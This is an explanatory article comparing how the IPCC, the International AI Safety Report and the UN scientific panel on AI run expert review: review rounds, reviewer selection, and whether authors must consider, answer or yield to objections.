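# Expert review and review editors in international AI risk reports

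## How international assessments are written, reviewed and signed off

An international assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge the state of knowledge on a subject for policymakers. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded in 1988. Two international assessments now cover artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report first appeared in full in January 2025, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a preliminary report in July 2026.

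Before publishing an assessment, authors send drafts to outside reviewers and revise them in response to comments. Each circulation of a draft to a defined group, with the revision that follows, is called a review round. The reviewers of an AI report include officials whose governments may regulate the technology, researchers who disagree about how dangerous it is, and staff of the companies that sell it. They will not all want the same changes. The volume of comments can also be large, and climate assessments receive tens of thousands. Someone therefore has to decide which objections to answer, and someone has to check that they were answered. The IPCC assigns the checking to review editors, at least two per chapter, whose job is to ensure that authors properly consider the comments.

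### Assessment and journal peer review

The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies that advised governments and international organisations, described an assessment in *Climate change assessments* (2010) as a process in which independent experts review and synthesise the existing knowledge that policymakers need for their decisions. Assessment in this sense involves no new research, so its reviewers ask whether the authors found the right studies, weighed them fairly, left something out, or wrote a sentence stronger than the evidence behind it, whereas a journal referee asks whether the researchers ran one study properly.

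Complaints like these can seldom be proved right or wrong. The Council's view was that authors should consider every reasonable position but need not give each one equal weight, or even describe it, and that choosing which to mention is a matter of professional judgment. Its committee also warned that authors tend to overrate their own views. One witness and some questionnaire respondents told the committee that chapters do not always cite positions the lead authors reject.

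The underlying sources may also need more scrutiny than journal referees have given them. According to an analysis that the Council cited, peer-reviewed articles made up 84 per cent of the references in the physical science volume of the IPCC's Third Assessment Report, but only 59 per cent in the volume on impacts and 36 per cent in the volume on cutting emissions. The rest included government reports, company documents and working papers. AI assessments also rely on such sources. In *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), its rulebook for the first AI Safety Report, the UK government accepted that the field was moving so fast that the authors would have to use some sources without peer review, and asked them to cite only high-quality ones. The review of the assessment may be the first time a critical outsider looks at how the authors have used such a source.

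International assessments are also reviewed on a larger scale than journal articles, which usually have two or three referees. By the IPCC's own count, reviewers sent in 206,478 comments on the drafts of its Sixth Assessment Report, more than twice the roughly 90,000 on its Fourth.

For a reviewer, the most important difference between a journal article and an international assessment is that no outside editor can block the main text of an assessment. A journal editor can reject an article or refuse to publish it until the authors have dealt with a referee's point. In the IPCC, the lead authors have the final say on their chapter. The Chair and the writers have the final say on the AI Safety Report, and the members of the UN panel decide the content of their own report. A reviewer's influence therefore depends on what the rules require those people to do with a comment.

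### The IPCC

The IPCC had 194 member governments when the InterAcademy Council examined it. The governments commission each assessment by agreeing on its scope and outline, and they elect the scientists who lead it. They also nominate many of the authors, but the scientific leaders make the selection. Three Working Groups write about the physical science of climate, the impacts of climate change, and ways of limiting emissions. Each chapter has a team of coordinating lead authors and lead authors, all volunteers, whose universities or laboratories often support their time.

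Each chapter goes through two rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second, which comes with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. The authors must reply in writing to every comment on both drafts. Governments then send written comments on a final version of the summary and meet in plenary session to sign off. They approve the summary line by line, negotiating the wording with the scientists, who determine its content. They accept the chapters as a whole, without line-by-line discussion.

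Having government delegates approve the summary gives governments a stake in the findings, since a minister cannot easily disown a text that the ministry's own delegate approved. It also involves political negotiators in the last stage of writing a scientific text. The Council recognized this danger, writing that government representatives must do their part without distorting the findings or asking scientists for answers they do not yet have.

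### Why the IPCC went to the InterAcademy Council

The IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007, but by early 2010 it was under attack. Readers had found errors in its Fourth Assessment Report, most notoriously a wrong date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. Shortly before, someone had released private e-mails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and elsewhere, many of them IPCC contributors, and critics took the messages as proof of attempts to misrepresent data. Opinion polls in the United States and Britain showed falling confidence in climate science. Many scientists replied that the report's main findings stood, and the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency agreed after reviewing the disputed volume on impacts, so the remaining questions were about the IPCC's procedures.

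In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's Chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review of how the IPCC produced its reports. The Council appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. They were asked to examine how the IPCC prepared and reviewed reports, handled the full range of scientific views, corrected errors, managed its work and communicated, but not to review climate science itself. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, signed the contract, worth $950,000, and several governments contributed. The committee finished in four months.

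The committee found that the organisation had outgrown its management structure. Between the first assessment and the fourth, the number of authors tripled, the length of the reports quadrupled and the number of reviewers more than doubled, while the basic management structure stayed the same. The relevant literature also grew, from about 5,000 publications in 1991–1995 to about 19,000 in 2001–2005. The committee judged the process successful overall, but thought that authors on a tight schedule did not always consider comments carefully.

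Much of the committee's evidence on that point was testimony. More than 400 people contributed through interviews, meetings and an open online questionnaire, including leading IPCC scientists and declared critics of the IPCC. Because the contributors were so varied, their testimony is a good guide to where people inside and outside the process saw it fail. It is weaker evidence of how often the process failed, because people volunteered their answers.

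### The International AI Safety Report

The AI Safety Report began at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK government named the IPCC as one of the models when it announced the guiding principles, but unlike with IPCC reports, no government approves any part of the AI report.

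The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 33 writers below the Chair, including two lead writers and three chapter leads. Two standing groups advise them. The Expert Advisory Panel consists of nominees of governments and international organisations. The edition lists 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, but not the United States. The Senior Advisers are 24 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, whom the Chair appoints under the 2024 rulebook. Companies and civil society organisations also review the draft. Industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so firms commented on an account of the risks of their own products.

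A Secretariat handles the administration, which under the rulebook includes collating the Advisory Panel's comments and coordinating the resulting edits. Its staff come from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, and from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so employees of one participating government help collect comments on the draft from the other governments' nominees. The UK government (2025) has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home for it.

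The Chair signs off the report, though the documents describe his authority in slightly different terms. The rulebook gives him the final say on scope, membership of the writing group and content down to the wording, including any point on which the Advisory Panel cannot agree. According to the 2026 edition, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the Chair's leadership, while he kept ultimate responsibility. The two accounts are consistent as long as the Chair and his writers agree. The rulebook covered only the two versions of the first report, and its drafters asked for a revision before any further report. In July 2025, the UK government web page that introduces it, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), carried an updated list of panel members and mentioned the forthcoming second report, but still described the 2024 document as the procedure.

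### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate and less detailed rules on review. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gave the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent a government or employer. They are to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, which should inform policy without prescribing it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible.

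An open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs: Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the AI Safety Report. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also sit on the UN panel and served as Senior Advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report. Because the two bodies have three people in common, agreement between them counts for somewhat less than agreement between bodies that share no members.

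The members published their preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after that first meeting, and the United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. On this panel, the authors also sign off on the report. The disclaimer in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) describes the text as a broad consensus, with no member expected to endorse every point. UN officials staff the Secretariat but do not direct the scientific work, and the findings do not need UN approval.

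The General Assembly set very few rules for outside review. Candidates had to commit to "meeting, drafting and reviewing", and the panel may consult external experts informally. The resolution does not provide for review rounds or a class of reviewers, and nobody outside the panel has a right to a reply. A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had left open how its independence is understood, secured and demonstrated. The report's exemption from UN approval partly answers that complaint, since governments cannot rewrite the findings. But the exemption does not show whether the members sought comments on their conclusions from anyone who might have disagreed.

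### Three levels of obligation

Reviewers can expect different treatment depending on whether authors must consider a comment, must respond to it, or face a reviewer with the power to block. An invented case shows how much these arrangements differ. Suppose a draft AI assessment contains the sentence "AI tools have increased the number of cyberattacks on hospitals" and cites two studies. A reviewer writes that both studies count the attacks that hospitals reported, that several countries made reporting compulsory during the same years, and that a third study, which corrects for this, finds no clear increase. This is a substantive comment, meaning one about evidence, reasoning, balance or omission, rather than an editorial comment about wording or layout.

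A duty to consider requires writers only to read a comment and weigh it. They might look up the third study, decide that it covers too few hospitals, and leave the sentence unchanged. The reviewer, seeing the same sentence in the published report, cannot tell whether anyone read the comment. The duty takes little time, which helps a report that has to keep up with AI. Bengio and colleagues describe this approach for the 2026 AI Safety Report, whose writers and Chair consider feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".

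A duty to respond requires authors to reply in writing, stating what they changed or why they changed nothing. The IPCC sets this level of duty for comments on its first and second drafts. In the hospital case, the reply might be "Accepted. The sentence now refers to reported attacks and cites all three studies," or "Rejected. The third study covers eleven hospitals in one country." The authors keep the last word, and a bad reason for rejecting a comment does not stop publication. But because the reason is in writing, other people can check it against the study. An obvious weakness is that a one-word reply ("Noted") looks like compliance.

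If a reviewer has the power to block, the text cannot be published until the objection is settled. The authors would have to reword the hospital sentence until the reviewer accepted it, delete it, or persuade the reviewer to drop the objection. If the reviewer is right, a misleading claim never reaches print, however rushed or stubborn the authors are. But a reviewer who is wrong could block the text just as easily. An employee of a company that sells AI tools to hospitals could hold up the sentence by declining to agree, without producing a third study.

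IPCC governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, but they don't have this power over the chapters. In the Sixth Assessment they sent 13,889 comments on the final drafts of the three Working Group reports. The IPCC promises written replies only to comments on the two earlier drafts, so a government that objects to a line in the final draft of the summary raises it at the plenary session, where governments approve the text.

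## Choosing reviewers and ordering the review rounds

The organisers of an assessment influence the comments they receive by choosing who reads the draft, in what order and for how long. The IPCC lets almost any expert register as a reviewer and spreads its rounds over more than a year, whereas the AI Safety Report invites its reviewers and finishes within months.

### Three rounds at the IPCC

The IPCC (2013) set minimum lengths for all three review rounds in Appendix A to its governing principles. The first two rounds cover the chapters, and the last, for governments only, covers the summary. The member governments can agree to exceptions.

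The IPCC's current assessment cycle, its seventh, began in July 2023, and its first report will cover climate change and cities. The IPCC (2024) gave each review round of that report exactly eight weeks.

| Round | Who comments | Minimum length | Dates for the cities report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Experts | Normally eight weeks, at least six | 17 October – 12 December 2025 |
| Second draft, with first draft of the summary | Governments and experts | Eight weeks | 8 May – 3 July 2026 |
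| Final draft of the summary | Governments | Eight weeks | 11 December 2026 – 5 February 2027 |

The timetable puts approval on 15–19 March 2027, 17 months after the first reviewers received a draft. The three rounds take 24 weeks, and authors' meetings, redrafting and the handling of comments fill the rest. Edwards (2022), a lead author of the physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment, describes the handling of comments in *Peer Review*. Support staff needed about four months to format the first draft, send it out for eight weeks and compile the comments. The authors kept writing in the meantime, so the text had often changed by the time they could answer a comment on it.

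For the first round, the scientists who lead a Working Group must seek reviewers with a range of views, specialisms and home regions, and invite as many experts as they can. The IPCC (2025) opened registration for the cities report a month before the review began. It also wrote to everyone who had been nominated by governments and others but not selected as an author or review editor, which is an easy way to reach qualified people who are already interested. It asked governments to encourage their own experts and published running figures on registered reviewers by country. Such figures let organisers see which regions are missing while there is still time to recruit. The IPCC reports that 1,365 experts registered for the first draft.

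Experts who register for the first draft are automatically registered for the second, so someone who objected to a sentence can see what the authors did with it. New reviewers can also join. For the IPCC's *Special Report on Climate Change and Cities*, they could register until 26 June 2026, a week before comments closed, according to the registration page. Each government sends one combined set of comments on the whole report, and its officials comment on the chapters on the same terms as the experts.

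Some text still gets no expert review. For the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC let authors cite papers accepted by journals as late as one to three months before the final draft was complete. Only governments receive the final draft, so no outside expert commented on any passage that authors added because of such a paper after the second round.

Review time has also become a political dispute. Governments have not agreed when to publish the three main volumes of the IPCC's seventh cycle, and failed for the sixth time at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and five other countries wanted the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions in 2029, after the UN's 2028 review of climate action. They argued that a compressed schedule would overburden reviewers, governments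 and scientists. Kenya also wanted more time. Joyce Kimutai, who represents it at the IPCC, argued in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process would not be inclusive. Her argument is reasonable, since scientists in poorer countries may struggle to take unpaid time away from their jobs, but it also suits governments that would prefer the reports to arrive late. The rules in Appendix A don't resolve the dispute, because they set minimum lengths for review but no maximum.

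### One consolidated draft for the AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues describe two review steps for the 2026 AI Safety Report. Outside subject specialists read early drafts. The writers then produced one consolidated draft and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, companies and civil society organisations. Most reviewers took part in only one of the two steps. The description includes no step in which the specialists see what became of their section in the consolidated draft, or in which the later reviewers see the revised text before publication.

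The description doesn't give the length of either step, but the contributor list dates the planning phase to February–July 2025, and the report came out in February 2026. If drafting began when planning ended, the writing, both reviews and the revisions took about seven months. Two eight-week rounds would have taken more than half of that, so the AI report's reviewers probably had less time than IPCC reviewers get. The organisers could settle this by publishing each round's opening and closing dates.

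The UN panel had even less time. Its members published their preliminary report 17 weeks after electing their co-chairs. Two review rounds on the IPCC's normal schedule would have left them one week to write it. The members could choose a slower schedule for the full report in 2027.

The AI Safety Report also has shorter editions called Key Updates. The Chair's team introduced them in 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first, published on 15 October, covered capabilities and risks. The second, published on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management.

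It is hard to establish who reviewed the key updates. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the Expert Advisory Panel, which "provided technical feedback only", and 23 Senior Advisers. It also thanks three researchers, Markus Anderljung, Tobin South and Leo Schwinn, for their support, comments and feedback. Unlike the 2026 report, it has no list of company or civil society reviewers. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits four Australian civil society and industry contributors on its web page *Second key update* (2025), and the same four on *First key update* (2025): the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. All four also reviewed the 2026 report, and the department edited both web pages in June 2026, so it may have carried the names over from the later document. The second update discusses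 the safety frameworks of at least 12 AI companies, so readers would want to know whether those companies commented on it.

The IPCC has a faster procedure for short documents called Technical Papers. Experts and governments get at least four weeks with a draft, and governments get at least four more with the revised version. However, a Technical Paper may only use material from IPCC reports that have already been fully reviewed. A Key Update describes new evidence, so its reviewers may be the first outsiders to check how the writers have used it. That is a reason to give them more time per page than reviewers of a Technical Paper get, even if the document is short.

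### Who reviews when anyone can register

The IPCC lets reviewers declare their own expertise and rejects only those who cannot show any relevant qualification. Edwards found that most reviewers of the first draft he worked on had real expertise. A few very active ones had no scientific affiliation and had published only blog posts or similar material. Some of them still caught significant errors, and an invitation list would almost certainly have left them out.

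Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, analysed the published comments and replies from the IPCC's Fourth and Fifth Assessments, mainly for the volume on impacts. They judged the process fit for purpose and the comments valuable. But the overwhelming majority of reviewers came from developed countries, although participation by developing countries appeared to have grown between the two assessments. Reviewers also commented more densely on the early sections of a chapter than on the later ones, even after the executive summaries, which come first and attract many readers, were excluded. The researchers concluded that some sections on specialised topics may escape in-depth review.

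Later sections probably drew fewer comments in the study because reviewers start at the beginning and run out of time. A section may also draw few comments because it is sound or uncontroversial, but it would be odd if such sections were usually at the end. Several of the researchers had helped to run the process they were studying, including Christopher Field, who co-chaired the Working Group on impacts for the Fifth Assessment. That may have made their overall verdict kinder, but it gives them no obvious motive to invent the gap in coverage. Their proposed remedies include training reviewers, giving them more recognition, and holding chapters to their page limits from an early stage.

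As another remedy, the Association of Polar Early Career Scientists and partner networks organised six group reviews of IPCC drafts between 2018 and 2021, with more than 600 participants from over 70 countries. *Engagement of early career researchers in collaborative assessments of IPCC reports* (2024) evaluates all six. The organisers chose applicants for their experience and motivation, while balancing gender, career stage and country. They trained the participants with a written guide and a webinar run with IPCC staff, and assigned them different sections of the draft. The organisers then merged the comments, removed duplicates and irrelevant remarks, and submitted a single file. The process took about six months from the call for applicants, while the IPCC review period lasted less than two months.

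The six groups wrote 14,532 comments, about 24 per participant. Of the comments they sorted, the organisers classed 36 per cent as substantive, a category for comments that identified an error, a missing topic or a better reference. They classed about half as editorial and judged most of the rest to be duplicates or unfit to send. About 12,000 comments reached the IPCC. PhD students did as well as postdoctoral researchers and faculty members at writing substantive comments. In the first group review, of a special report on the ocean and ice, the participants wrote 17 per cent of all the comments on the draft.

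These figures show that a trained group can produce many comments quickly, but not that the chapters improved, because the evaluation counted substantive comments without tracing which ones changed the text. The groups were also less varied than the total of 70 countries suggests. In the first two reviews, about nine in ten applicants lived in high-income countries. That share fell to between 60 and 78 per cent in the later four, but in every review at most 1 per cent of applicants lived in low-income countries. Recruiting through mailing lists appears to reach young scientists in middle-income countries far better than those in the poorest.

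### Whom the AI report invited

The AI Safety Report has no open registration for reviewers. Its 2026 edition names 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations as reviewers, in addition to the Senior Advisers and the government nominees. It also thanks about 70 "informal reviewers" by name, including the labour economist David Autor. They were probably the specialists who read the early drafts, though the report does not state this.

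The companies that reviewed the draft range from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to Digital Umuganda, a small Rwandan language-technology firm. No Chinese company is on the list, although China nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel and two of the Senior Advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. xAI and Amazon are also missing.

Some connections to industry are harder to see. The report lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software companies, under civil society. It names the informal reviewers without their employers, so readers won't see the connection to Google unless they already know that James Manyika is an executive there. These connections don't disqualify anyone, since company staff may be the only people who know how a particular safeguard works in practice, and their comments can correct real mistakes. But readers can weigh a company's part in the review only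 if the report identifies it. The UK government wrote of the first edition that industry and governments had no influence over the content, and also that the review included valuable input from industry leaders. Both can be true only if "influence" means control, because companies are sent a draft so that they can change it with good arguments.

Some reviewers also have ties to the writers. Five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 draft also employed one of its writers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment. One of the Senior Advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf, works at the same institute in Tübingen as Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter. These reviewers could still count as independent under the IPCC's rules, which require only that an expert had no part in preparing the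 chapter under review. The standard has to be loose in a small field, or the best-qualified readers would be ineligible. Organisers could make it more demanding by also ensuring that every section has at least one reader with no colleague among its writers.

The General Assembly appointed Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir to the UN panel in the month the 2026 report came out, so their seats cannot have affected their advice on it much. The overlap matters more for the UN's 2027 report. If the panel looks for outside critics among the writers and advisers of the AI Safety Report, it will be asking people who have already worked with three of its members. A better source is the more than 2,500 people who applied unsuccessfully for a seat on the panel, and the panel could write to them as the IPCC writes to nominees it has not selected.

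Inviting reviewers gives organisers control over their expertise and protects the writers' time. The first draft of the cities report drew more than 32,000 comments. An open call that drew as many would bring nearly 1,000 for each of the AI report's 33 writers. But the Chair appoints the Senior Advisers, so he picks some of his own report's reviewers. A mix of invitation and open call would work better than either alone. The Secretariat could invite specialists for every section, then admit volunteers in groups that sort and merge their own comments before submitting them, as the polar scientists did. The groups should keep the comments they leave out, so that someone can check whether they dropped a good one.

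Edwards raises a problem that affects both models. Reviewers' names appear beside their comments, and he suspects that chapter teams give more weight to comments from senior scientists. Someone writing an AI risk report may well read a remark from Geoffrey Hinton more carefully than the same remark from an unknown group in Nairobi. The Secretariat could hide names while the writers draft their replies, and show only whether each reviewer comes from a company, a government or elsewhere.

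### How many rounds, and in what order

A second round catches the mistakes that authors make while correcting the first draft. In the invented sentence about cyberattacks on hospitals, for example, the writers might change "cyberattacks" to "reported cyberattacks" in the chapter but forget to change it in the executive summary. The reviewer who raised the objection would probably notice this at once, but in the AI report's sequence, that reviewer may never see the text again before publication.

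The argument against a second round is that it delays publication. The first Key Update reported that leading systems could complete over 60 per cent of a set of real software engineering problems, but by the day of publication the figure had passed 70 per cent, according to AAP's copy of the press release. Another eight weeks of review would have made the number even more out of date. However, a benchmark score is easy to update, and most of what reviewers need to check goes out of date more slowly, such as whether a study supports the claim or whether the writers have left out opposing evidence.

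The AI report could keep its schedule and still get most of the benefit of a second review round. Writers could mark every passage they had changed in substance, then send those passages and the executive summary back to the people who had commented on them for two more weeks of review. The IPCC doesn't always require two full rounds. Its Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the other volumes, goes through a single round with experts and governments together, because the underlying text has already been reviewed. There would be some case for treating an AI report the same way if it were assembled from early drafts that specialists had read thoroughly, but only if consolidation hadn't changed the substance of those drafts.

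Sending a draft to specialists first, as the AI report does, makes sense. If a chapter rests on a misread study, it is much easier to fix the problem before 30 government nominees have commented on the chapter's conclusions. The nominees also avoid arguing over sentences that the writers are about to delete. The risk is that a specialist approves a careful paragraph and the writers later shorten it into a careless one for the summary. Each specialist should therefore receive both their finished section and the summary sentences that draw on it. Checking these would take perhaps an hour and would catch the kind of error that a generalist is least able to notice.

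### Finding a section that no qualified person has read

Under Appendix A, the IPCC's co-chairs must seek "complete coverage of all content" in each review round. They cannot judge coverage from the total number of comments. Suppose a 12-page section on AI and biological weapons receives 40 comments, of which 37 concern wording and the other three come from an economist and two lawyers. It is possible that no biologist has read the section.

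Silence is just as ambiguous, because a reviewer who found nothing wrong and a reviewer who never got that far both leave the section blank. The simplest remedy is to ask all reviewers to list the sections they read from start to finish, including those on which they had no comment. The Secretariat can then set each section beside the people who read it and the subjects on which they have published. It should do this halfway through the round, while there is still time to act, and should look for sections where:

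- nobody who has published on the subject reports having read the text;
- all the comments are editorial;
- the only qualified readers work for companies whose products the section discusses, or alongside its writers.

Qualified reviewers may still read a section only lightly, as happened in the first review of the passage that gave the wrong date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. The Secretariat should ask a named person to open the cited source for each claim that policymakers are most likely to repeat and check that it supports the claim.

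When a section has no qualified reader, a general appeal for more reviewers is unlikely to help, since it will mostly bring in more people who start at page one. The Secretariat should approach individuals and send them only the neglected section, with a deadline they can meet. The section's reference list is a good place to find reviewers, especially researchers whose studies the writers cite and dispute. A fee may be reasonable for people whose employers do not give them time for this work. In the next round, the Secretariat can assign sections, as the early-career groups did, or ask reviewers to start at different points in the draft.

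Sometimes no suitable reviewer will be free, or the only people who understand a subject will work for the firms involved. The writers can then limit the section to claims that outsiders were able to check. If the subject is too important to shorten, they should state at the top of the section that no independent specialist reviewed it.

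## Deciding whose objections must be answered

Some reviewers can require a response to their comments and a few can block the text, but most have no guarantee that anyone will read what they send. The table shows whether each reviewing group in the three bodies can block the text, and whether its comments must be considered or answered.

| Reviewing group | Duty to consider | Duty to respond | Power to block |
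|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC: experts, on the chapters | Yes | Yes | No |
| IPCC: governments, on the chapters | Yes | Yes | Not single passages, though together they accept the whole |
| IPCC: governments, on the final summary | Yes | No, but they can raise the point in plenary session | Yes, line by line |
| AI Safety Report: Expert Advisory Panel (2024 rules) | Yes | No, but the Chair must seek agreement before he decides | No |
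| AI Safety Report: Senior Advisers | Yes | No | No |
| AI Safety Report: companies and civil society groups | Yes | No | No |
| AI Safety Report: specialists who read early drafts | Yes | No | No |
| UN panel: outside experts | None stated | No | No |
| UN panel: governments and UN bodies | None stated | No | No |

The IPCC is the only one of the three bodies that must reply to its reviewers in writing, and the only one that lets anyone outside the writing team block a sentence.

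### Authors and governments at the IPCC

The IPCC's written rule on comments is looser than its practice. The 2013 version of Appendix A requires lead authors to "take account of" comments when they revise the text, and review editors to ensure that substantive comments receive "appropriate consideration". Neither requirement mentions a reply. Authors have to respond because, under another clause, the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments together with the authors' responses, and readers would see a gap beside any comment left unanswered.

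Governments accept the chapters only as a whole, so delegates could in principle refuse an entire volume. But according to Appendix A, the length and technical detail of the chapters limit what delegates can change at a session. A ministry that objects to one paragraph of a chapter therefore has no stronger claim than a professor who does.

Governments have much more power over the Summary for Policymakers, which the co-chairs of the Working Group draft. Delegates approve it line by line and by consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence. Once a Working Group has approved its summary, the full IPCC cannot change it, because every government could have attended the approval session. For the Synthesis Report, Appendix A sets aside five to seven working days for delegates to approve a summary of 5–10 pages line by line and go through a longer text of 30–50 pages about a page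 at a time.

Delegates cannot write whatever they like, because by approving the summary they also certify that it is consistent with the facts in the full report. The coordinating lead authors should be consulted to make sure that it is. But delegates can leave things out. Suppose the invented sentence about cyberattacks on hospitals had reached such a summary, with "cyberattacks" corrected to "reported cyberattacks". A government embarrassed by the state of its own hospitals could still object, and late on the last evening the scientists might agree to drop the sentence. The chapter would still contain it, but most officials read only the summary.

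After governments have accepted the chapters, authors may still change them to match the summary, and must list those changes in writing. Most of the changes are probably small, but a phrase that delegates negotiated for the summary can end up in a chapter they had no right to edit.

### The Chair and his advisers

No reviewer can block any part of the AI Safety Report, because the UK government's 2024 rulebook leaves the final decision to the Chair (paragraphs 16 and 17). The rulebook sets out a procedure for handling objections only from the government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel.

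A nominee can object at a panel meeting that the hospital sentence rests on studies of reported attacks. Paragraph 24 calls for at least two meetings during the development of each report, with the Chair presiding. Under paragraph 28, the Secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. If another nominee wants to keep the sentence unchanged, paragraph 31 has the Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the panel to an agreement. If the meetings end without one, paragraph 32 leaves the decision to the Chair. A nominee who still disagrees with the near-final version can ask for a dissent note.

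This goes further than a duty to consider nominees' objections, because the Chair has to try for agreement before he decides. But he doesn't have to give reasons, and the procedure covers only disagreements among the nominees. If every nominee told the Chair that the sentence was wrong and his writers insisted that it was right, the panel would already have its consensus, but the rules would not require him to act on it.

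How the Secretariat collates comments can decide what happens to an objection. One nominee might write that the two studies count only reported attacks, and another that the sentence is alarmist. If the Secretariat merges these comments into "some members have concerns about the hospital claim", the report's writers lose the point about reported attacks, which is the only part they could have checked. The rulebook does not specify whether the Chair sees the original comments or a digest. He should see the originals, particularly since some of the collators work for one of the participating governments.

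There are good reasons to let one person decide. Thirty nominees who each had a veto could stall a report that has to appear every year, and would probably agree only on bland sentences. With a single Chair, readers also know whom to hold responsible, though the 2026 edition weakens that accountability with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the Chair's views, or those of any individual adviser or government.

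Other reviewers of the draft have less to rely on. Paragraph 19 of the rulebook asks the Senior Advisers to give the writers "direction, advice, and support". This sounds like a stronger role than that of the nominees, who only advise, but the dispute steps do not apply to the Senior Advisers. The rulebook does not mention companies or civil society groups as reviewers. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say only that the team used feedback from all these groups "where appropriate", and the people who wrote the criticised text decide what is appropriate.

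The lack of any procedure for disputes is mostly right for companies, since a developer with a formal right to dispute the description of its own product could wear the writers down. But it also affects a civil society group that has found a misquoted study, and a Senior Adviser who knows the literature better than the chapter's writers do. A Senior Adviser has some informal leverage, because it would be embarrassing if a well-known adviser withdrew from the report, but few small organisations could make that threat.

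It is also doubtful whether the nominees' procedure still applies. The rulebook covered only the two versions of the first report (paragraph 15). By October 2025 the UK government had posted no replacement on its web page, and none has been found since. In their account of the 2026 process, Bengio and colleagues describe the Expert Advisory Panel as giving technical feedback only and don't mention a dispute procedure. A nominee who lost an argument over the 2026 edition had no rule to cite that was clearly in force. The Chair may well have followed the old steps anyway, and a short statement from the Secretariat would settle the question.

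### An Irish objection about human rights

At least one government nominee has described an objection that the writers addressed. Ciarán Seoighe, deputy chief executive of the funding agency Research Ireland, was Ireland's nominee for the 2025 edition. He told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that experts in Ireland had pressed for the report to cover AI's effects on fundamental human rights. Ireland flagged objections to earlier drafts, and "the team in the UK" dealt with them in later versions.

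Seoighe described himself as a conduit for Irish researchers, and named Barry O'Sullivan, Alan Smeaton and Susan Leavy, a specialist in AI ethics. The objection therefore came from scientists but reached the Chair through a government appointee. According to Seoighe, Leavy joined the core writing group. She was a Senior Adviser to the 2026 edition. Under the 2024 rules, the same point about human rights would have had a weaker claim to an answer if she had raised it as a Senior Adviser than if Seoighe had passed it on.

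The interview is good evidence that the writers listened to a small country, but poor evidence of how they handle a hard dispute. Seoighe was speaking when a report he had helped with was published, and he didn't describe what changed in the text. Ireland was also asking the writers to add something, which rarely upsets anyone, and he gave no sign that another government resisted. The real test of paragraph 32 would be a case where two nominees want opposite things, such as one who wants a paragraph on state surveillance and another who wants it removed. It isn't publicly known whether the Chair has ever had to decide such a case.

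Ireland's success did not give it a lasting claim. For 2026 the Chair's team narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect other assessments, such as the UN panel's, to take up broader concerns, including human rights, fairness and privacy. The change followed what Bengio calls extensive consultation, but the rulebook would have let the Chair make it alone, because he has the final decision on scope. An objection about what a report leaves out is worth raising before drafting starts, but reviewers don't see the text until later.

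### The UN panel's unwritten rules

The General Assembly left the UN panel to write its own rules. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles. At the panel's first meeting, in March 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that they would establish their working methods within a few months while also delivering an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). A plenary of all member governments decides the IPCC's rules of procedure, whereas the UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to draw up its rules and then apply them.

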